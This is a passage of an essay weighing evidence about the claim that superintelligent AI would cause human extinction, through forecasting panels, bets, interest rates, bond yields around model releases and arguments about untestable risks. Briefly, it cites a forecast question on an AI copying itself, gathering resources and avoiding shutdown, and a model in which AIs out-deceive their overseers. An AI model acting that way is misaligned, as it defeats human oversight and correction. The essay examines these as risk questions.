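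They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, not about whether it will kill anyone. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk, so the tournament gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38% over the other.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that puts new questions to a large panel every month or two. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

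Other answers will take longer to check. AIgazine reports that the experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform people at software engineering and independently make major medical breakthroughs. They also expected AI to be involved in 18% of American working hours by then, up from about 4%.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute describes an eighth round, from June 2026. The institute asked panelists when they expected AGI and how AI would affect human society by 2040. They had answered the second question once before, in the summer of 2025.

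Asking the same question more than once allows a check that a single forecast doesn't. By conservation of expected evidence, people who have properly accounted for what they know can't predict which way their own forecasts will move next. If a panel's date for AGI keeps getting earlier from round to round, its members are probably reacting too slowly to the news, and could improve their forecasts by making larger revisions right away. But this only checks forecasts of when AI will arrive, and the panel could become very good at those without anyone learning what a superintelligence would do.

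### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. If worried people and sceptics could agree on some cruxes that events will settle within a few years, they would have a test that doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence.

The institute tried to find such questions in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, 11 in a "concerned" group and 11 in a sceptical one. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

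The two groups then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AIs for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point out of twenty.

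Each group can expect the gap to close even though it can't expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction. It thinks the other group has misjudged what the evidence will show, so it can expect that group's estimate to move.

The small size of the effect has a lot to do with how far apart the groups started. Suppose METR made a finding that both groups considered ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, their estimates would change as follows:

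concerned: 20% → 71%

sceptical: 0.12% → 1.2%

Both groups have responded correctly to the same strong evidence, and the gap has grown from 20 points to 70. If the finding were instead ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the concerned group's estimate would fall to about 2.4% and the gap would almost disappear. Raising the sceptics' estimate to 20% would require a likelihood ratio of about 208, and few observations short of an actual disaster are that decisive.

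By the participants' own estimates, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after one of the best early tests they could find. This gives some support to critics who say that no observation could refute the extinction claim in time, but it counts equally against sceptics who think events will soon prove them right. The estimates are also only guesses by 22 people, made after two months, about what would persuade them, and those guesses could be wrong.

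The groups were much closer when asked about a broader range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. So part of their dispute was about speed. The tournament results show that superforecasters in particular expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. A sceptic whose 0.12% estimate depended on slow AI progress now has a reason to raise it, even without having seen any AI do anything hostile.

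### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can then use the money before the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

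Caplan pointed out that this was mainly a bet on interest rates. Over 13 years, $100 at 5.5% a year above inflation grows to:

$100 × 1.055^13 ≈ $200

If safe investments had paid 5.5% after inflation, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting. They paid much less, so he was making a loan at a good rate.

Caplan's acceptance of the bet reveals little about how unlikely he thought doom was. At a real return of 2%, his $100 would have grown to about $129 elsewhere, so the bet has a higher expected return as long as the chance of getting the $200 is above about 65%. His acceptance shows only that he put the combined chance of doom and of Yudkowsky failing to pay at less than about 35%. He considered the worry fanciful, but someone who put the chance of extinction at 30% could have made the same bet.

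We can learn even less from Yudkowsky's side of the bet, because nobody would repay an ordinary loan after extinction either. The economist Scott Sumner raised this point in the comments when he asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Whether or not the world ended, an ordinary loan would have been better for Yudkowsky than the bet if he could have borrowed $100 for 13 years at less than 5.5% above inflation, and worse if lenders would have charged him more. We therefore can't infer from his choice between the two how likely he thought extinction was.

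He said in the same comments that he had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit this by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". A win for Caplan in 2030 would not refute the extinction claim either, because the claim has no date and applies only if someone builds a superintelligence.

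*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, between Caplan and Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. The bet runs for less than four years, so the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year. If Colburn's alternative was to leave his savings earning 2%, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 at about 46% or more. This bet is better evidence of belief than the first, although people will also pay a few hundred dollars to make a point in public.

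Caplan thinks anyone who really expected doom would borrow as much as possible and enjoy the time left, and says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing so. This is some evidence about how confident doomers are that the end is near. But someone who borrows and spends this way will be bankrupt for most of a decade if doom comes ten years later than they expected. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people can still prevent extinction, and someone who hopes to help has a reason to stay solvent. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* gives two common answers to why worried people don't bet. Some say they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and others say markets will always be irrational about something so unforeseeable. Buying Nvidia shares is evidence that they expected AI to be valuable, but optimists expected that too.

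A bet can instead be about events people will live to see. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if AI's effect on the world economy is dramatic enough by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who has written a lot about AI risk, suspects that the change will be dramatic but is undecided whether it will be good or bad, so the bet is not about extinction.

The bet closest to the extinction claim appears in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post. A reader using the name "entirelyuseless" says that he or she paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world is not destroyed. The bet has no deadline, and Yudkowsky loses only if the claim, or something very like it, is false. He accepted odds of 100 to 1, though $1,000 is not much to risk on such an important belief. The reader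 thought the main uncertainty was whether anyone would ever build a superintelligence. The two would also have to agree on what counts as one and how long the world must survive afterward, and the comment doesn't mention either.

### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Investors bet far more than $1,000 on the future every day. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich.

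The reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to die next year has little reason to put money aside, and neither does someone who expects to be wildly rich. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remain. Chow and colleagues summarise this with a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), g is the expected growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to see it. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

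Actual rates have been far below that. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin puts it at 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He concludes that financial markets aren't pricing in the economic transformation that some people in San Francisco expect from AI soon. He treats the test as a rough check because it could rule out 30% growth but would not reliably detect 5%.

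The formula also shows how large a risk of extinction investors would have to expect before the test could detect it. A steady annual risk adds roughly its own size to ρ. The concerned group's 20% chance by 2100 is about 0.3% a year, and nobody could distinguish a rise of 0.3 percentage points from the effects of everything else that moves interest rates. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is about 7% a year, which would be easy to detect. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon, but they are compatible with a level of risk that most people would find appalling.

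Interest rates are even weaker evidence about the extinction claim. An investor who believed that any superintelligence would kill everyone could still be happy with a 2% bond if they thought nobody would build a superintelligence for a century. And if rates soared, the formula wouldn't show whether investors expected paradise or extinction.

The growth half of the theory has reasonable evidence behind it, since countries with higher real rates have tended to grow faster afterwards. For the extinction half, Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence and relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support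 the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives. But economists think that expecting a disaster with survivors would lower interest rates, because people would save to get through it. Investors' fear that AI would kill 90% of humanity might therefore push rates down, even if fear that it would kill everyone might push them up.

Prices are informative only if someone profits by correcting them. Chow and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks markets are wrong about AI can bet that real interest rates will rise, and estimate that at least $1 trillion is available in US government bonds alone. A trader who expects extinction would make that money only if other investors came to agree while there was still time to spend it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come with little warning. If so, the trade may never pay, and a low interest rate doesn't show that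 well-informed people have considered the danger and dismissed it.

### Bond yields around new models

Studying how interest rates change around AI news avoids some of these problems. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors thought each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer, yields (the returns bonds offer at their current price) should have risen.

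They fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around those. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, the fall was significant at the 5% level over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days on either side.

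They also divided the releases into 17 where the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier and 13 where it moved later. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, which makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) applied a similar method. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

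On the simplest reading of the Ramsey rule, this means that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or less chance of extinction. Neither is easy to believe. Economists have offered several other explanations:

- AI may make the owners of shares richer while threatening other people's wages. If the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, they will save more and yields will fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
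- Faster growth would make it easier for the US government to pay its debts. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra tenth of a point of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets took full account of it. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default.
- AI gains may go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they get and so increase the demand for safe assets.

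Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to the formula itself, pointing out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists largely of new kinds of goods, people may want to save to buy them, and rates need not rise.

In Maresca's model, investors can expect an economic transformation while long-term rates stay low, which is a serious problem for the original test. The theory then fits both high and low rates, unless someone can say in advance which investors will gain.

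Andrews and Farboodi found one way to look for extinction separately. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless if everyone were dead, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change, most clearly for bonds with nine or more years to run, so changing fears of extinction can't fully explain the fall in yields, though they could explain part of it. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the releases affected investors only by changing the chance of an extreme outcome, the average release lowered that chance by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But their "extreme outcome" includes both human extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, and bonds would be worthless in either.

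## How should one reason about a danger that cannot be safely tested?

Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to find out what happens, so people have to decide how far to trust arguments about something unprecedented. Sceptics tend to say that such arguments deserve very little trust. Defenders of the extinction claim reply that every prediction about superintelligence, including a reassuring one, depends on an argument of this kind.

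### The case for experience

The 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that we learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody could work out by pure thought that fire burns, for example. "A superintelligence would kill everyone" is a claim about cause and effect, so on Hume's view it needs support from experience. Hume also warned people making plans against connecting too long a chain of consequences, because "something is sure to happen" that upsets the reasoning.

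A critic who applies Hume to AI adds that no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor. The critic concludes only that people should be much less certain about whether AI is safe and give more weight to experiments on real systems. If Hume is right, a superintelligence would also need experiments, not just thought, to invent a deadly technology, and running them would slow it down.

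One reader took this to mean that companies should build stronger AIs, perhaps under strict regulation, to get the missing evidence. That makes sense if the danger grows gradually, but if the extinction claim is true, the experiment that produces that evidence would also kill everyone.

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but may also have contributed to the Wars of Religion. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments tend towards predictions of doom, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than to explain how a complicated society will hold together.

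Tyler Cowen has asked people who worry about AI extinction risk to publish their models. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his complaint on the EconTalk podcast that, after about twenty years of discussion, there wasn't a single one. People who worry about Covid or the climate have models that anyone can examine and test against data. Someone responded by building a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AIs are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to its maker, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought that any model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge".

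Epidemic models can use infection rates from earlier outbreaks, but there are no earlier superintelligences to measure. Another participant compared the task to predicting, millions of years ago, that the descendants of apes would wipe out the giant ground sloths. The apes weren't killing any sloths, so there was no trend to extend. A modeller would have had to guess that the apes' descendants would invent weapons, and the prediction would have depended far more on that guess than on the equations.

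Cowen's two positions are also hard to reconcile. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, publishing a model won't make them predictable, though it would make its author's assumptions easier to criticise.

### Past returns

Yudkowsky replied to this kind of empiricism in 2024 with a parable, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. The spokesperson for Bernie Bankman's Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones, says that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money after two years. He predicts the same for the next investors, calls this pure observation, and dismisses all doubts as theory. The Epistemologist answers that the payments so far fit both an honest fund and a fraud, so people need a theory about where the money comes from to predict the next payment.

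The spokesperson then calls the fraud theory unfalsifiable, because the Epistemologist can't say whether the scheme will collapse within two years. The Epistemologist compares this to a dispute between someone who says a coin is fair and someone who says it always lands heads. A single tail would refute the always-heads theory, while no single flip could refute the fair-coin theory, but that is no reason to assume that coins found in the street always land heads.

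This is a good reply to the complaint about falsifiability, but it leaves out what the bolder theory gains when it survives a test. Each head doubles the odds that the coin always lands heads, and ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. Suppose, similarly, that a fraud has a 50% chance of collapsing in any two-year period and an honest fund never collapses. Each successful period then halves the odds of fraud. An investor might start with odds of 99 to 1 that Bankman is a fraud, because honest funds almost never earn 20% a year. After ten years of perfect payments, the odds would still be about 3 to 1:

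99 / 2^5 ≈ 3.1

Several readers objected that a real empiricist would look beyond Bankman's payments to what ordinary investments earn and to the long history of financial fraud, and would conclude that the company was a scam. I think this is the best reply from Hume's side. The parable is persuasive partly because we can draw on that history, and we have no comparable history for superintelligence.

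The Epistemologist has a partial answer. Nobody has watched an investment fund go through a thermonuclear war, but anyone can predict that Bankman's payments would stop, because people know what nuclear weapons do. Experience with the parts of a situation can therefore support a prediction about the whole, even when the whole is new. But the extinction claim depends partly on what training does to an AI's goals, which people understand far less well than bombs.

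### Choosing what to compare

Another reader defended the parable by pointing out that the empiricist still has to choose which group to compare Bankman with, and that this choice takes a theory about which similarities matter. Bankman is one of the people who have always paid their investors so far, but he is also one of the people who offer deals that sound too good to be true.

The choice is much harder for AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, imagines someone who says that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity. Alexander could answer that about a dozen times a species has given rise to a more intelligent one, such as *Homo erectus* from *Homo habilis*, and that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, shows how much depends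 on the choice:

probability of extinction next time = (past extinctions + 1) / (past cases + 2)

inventions: 1/102 ≈ 1%

successor species: 13/14 ≈ 93%

The rule assumes that the next case is drawn at random from the same source as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for both lists. Alexander offers the second list to show that the exercise is pointless, and biologists would dispute some of its entries.

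Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with past cases can be useful only if there is one defensible class of cases to use and the new case resembles its members as closely as they resemble each other. For example, someone can predict when they will finish this year's holiday shopping from when they finished in earlier years. Superintelligence doesn't meet either condition, so neither Laplace estimate deserves much weight.

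Critics also complained that nobody argues like the spokesperson. A later reviewer of the parable looked for anyone who said in 2024 that AI must be safe because it hadn't killed everyone yet, and found no one. Someone else suggested Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's essay as an example. The reviewer replied, rightly I think, that they instead predict how AIs with alien drives would behave and compare this with how AIs do behave. The parable refutes a slogan that serious critics seldom rely on, and it doesn't show that AI resembles a fraud. Its Epistemologist more or less accepts this, and says that people should argue about how the world works instead of using a rule of method to end the discussion.

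### When being untestable counts against a claim

Vojtech Kovarik, who led the study of what a formal model would have to contain, asked on LessWrong when people are wrong to treat a claim's unfalsifiability as evidence against it. He wanted examples of claims that we now know are true but that people in another situation couldn't have tested.

Kovarik's best candidate was a community that has always lived in an underground bunker. Its members would see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's theory of gravity would seem needlessly strange. A commenter replied that they could still do Henry Cavendish's experiment, which measures the tiny attraction between lead balls with a rod hanging from a wire. Kovarik conceded the point. Another commenter offered a better example from cosmology. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried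 distant galaxies out of view. An astronomer of that time who suggested that billions of other galaxies existed would be right but could not check.

If nobody can test a claim in practice, nobody can test its denial either, so untestability can't count directly against both. It can still count indirectly, because people who defend a false claim have a motive to keep it away from evidence, and untestable claims may therefore be false more often than others. This is a weaker reason to doubt the extinction claim, which is hard to test because of what it predicts, however honest its defenders are. If they also explained away every early sign against them, which is one of the problems Norton looks for, that would be a better reason for suspicion. One commenter thought the suspicious combination is an untestable claim held with great confidence, and Kovarik agreed. That is a fair criticism of people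 who say they are nearly certain of extinction, but it applies much less to those who say it is a serious possibility.

It is also easy to confuse an unproven claim with a disproven one. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. Suppose a study would detect this spread 90% of the time if it occurred, and would never report it by mistake. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and be strong evidence against the spread. If nobody does the study, the lack of findings has a ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way.

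### From uncertainty to safety, or to doom

Alexander mainly accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, people would worry even though nobody knew what it was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't bring the chance that they would kill us down to 1%, because there is no reason to think all hundred are equally likely.

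The charge is only partly fair. Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of stability that Americans are used to is ending anyway. He adds that AI could help people deal with other threats to humanity. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes stopping AI would be safe. But two uncertain options may not be equally dangerous, and Cowen makes them hard to compare by calling extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number.

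Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this rule can produce the opposite mistake. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. A person who starts at 50% for extinction just because that is the statement under discussion is treating uncertainty as evidence for extinction.

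Worried people ask how the world would look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone. To Garfinkel, who reviewed Yudkowsky's older forecasts, they seem to assume a high starting estimate of the risk, which evidence then has to lower. Garfinkel starts from a low estimate and wants arguments to raise it. Evidence and arguments can't move anyone very far on such a hard question, so people's different starting points explain much of the enormous range in their estimates.

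Garfinkel also suspects that people who study threats to humanity worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists have models that they can check against past changes in temperature, so they can rule some outcomes out. People who study AI risk have mostly analogies and abstract arguments, so they can't. He thinks that most alarming possibilities would look less alarming if people understood them better, but that worrying about them now can still be rational. Suppose that someone puts a danger at 10%, and thinks there is a 90% chance that a full understanding would lower this to 1%. By conservation of expected evidence, the other 10% of the time it must raise the estimate to 91%:

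0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

So this person should expect to be reassured but still take the danger seriously. The same rule limits how confident a sceptic can be. Someone who sees a 10% chance that later evidence will justify an estimate of 5% must already put the danger at 0.5% or more.

### Earlier predictions of doom

People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Their arguments still persuaded many people, so finding a new one persuasive is weaker evidence than it feels. This is a reason to be less confident in any new argument for doom.

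But survivors would see the same unbroken record of failed predictions even if one in ten predictions of extinction were right. Some philosophers and scientists infer that we tend to underestimate any danger that would have prevented us from existing, an effect they call the "anthropic shadow".

One critic of this idea imagines people who each hold a blue tile and flip a biased coin many times. When a head comes up, the tile may be painted red. People whose tiles are still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because the tile's color adds no information beyond the flips themselves. By analogy, the critic argues, survivors should estimate the danger from their history without adjusting for the fact that they survived. One reply is that a person with a red tile can look at it, whereas nobody is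 left to observe an extinction. Whether this difference matters is still disputed.

The record of past warnings is more useful for disasters that leave survivors, but it is mixed. Many people feared that overpopulation would cause mass deaths that never came, while other warnings of mass death, such as those before the Second World War, were right. A sound warning can also seem wrong several times before the harm occurs. Alexander imagines someone who takes increasing doses of an untested drug while a friend warns each time that it may not be safe, without claiming that any particular dose will kill. Nothing happens at 100, 250 or 500 milligrams, so the person stops listening, takes 1,000 and dies.

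*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a mistake in a safety report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a kind of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Before the collider opened, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because even if planets were often destroyed, any observers would be on one that had survived.

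Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year. Survivors can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by finding evidence other than their own survival.

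### Doubting the argument itself

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its chance if the expert's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

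Flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even careful physicists who know the stakes can leave something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they hadn't accounted for how one form of lithium would react.

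Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt pulls very high estimates down. Suppose that the case for the extinction claim, if sound, makes extinction 95% likely once someone builds a superintelligence. Suppose also that it has an even chance of being sound, and that extinction would still be 5% likely if it isn't, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Then:

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5

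Doubt about the argument has reduced near-certainty of extinction to an even chance. To keep an estimate of 90%, someone would have to be about 94% sure that the argument was sound, which is hard to justify when so many of its premises are disputed. But doubt doesn't remove the danger. To get the risk below 1%, a sceptic would have to be about 99% sure that the argument was unsound, even if extinction were impossible in that case.

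Further arguments can reduce this doubt if they don't share the first one's weaknesses. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made should evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that if stable black holes could quickly swallow the Earth, cosmic rays would already have made some that destroyed dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a theory of a catastrophe correctly predicts smaller, more frequent accidents.

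### Who has to prove what

People who agree on a probability can still disagree about who has to prove their case. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors treat many patients who turn out to be fine as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one would be worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake.

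Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

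Price suggests one in ten million as a very rough upper limit on the risk from a technology that might kill everyone, which is about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or 12,000 times Price's limit. By his standard, even their estimate would be far too high to ignore.

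One objection to a rule like Price's is that it would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Sceptics can still reject the AI case, but they would have to argue that the proposed mechanism isn't plausible or that the probabilities are much too high.

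*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on people who want to build AGI, who would have to show that its risks are manageable. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, puts the burden on the people who are worried about AI. He thinks they need a more convincing case and are too willing to restrict freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. If they are wrong, a ban would deprive people of all the benefits that AI could have brought.

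Whoever bears the burden of proof also needs to know how much proof is enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets a standard that nobody could meet. He argues that people can't control superintelligence permanently, and Koçak and colleagues list his premises: existential risks allow no second chance, so the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and nobody has managed that with complex software.

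*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) recommends that developers prove a system safe before they deploy it. Alan Turing's work implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is safe, but developers could design a particular system that can be proved safe. The proof would guarantee safety only if, among other things, the software that checked it was reliable and the proof's definition of safety matched what people mean by the word. A proof would therefore reduce P(not A), but not to zero, and someone would still have to decide what remaining probability was acceptable.

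People who want to ban superintelligence also have a burden of proof. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a proposed treaty that would forbid countries to develop superintelligence or, because nobody knows how much more progress that would take, to do anything that brought it materially closer. Supporters of such a treaty have to show that it is the best way to prevent a catastrophe and that countries need to adopt it now. Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues for those two claims far less fully than for the danger itself.
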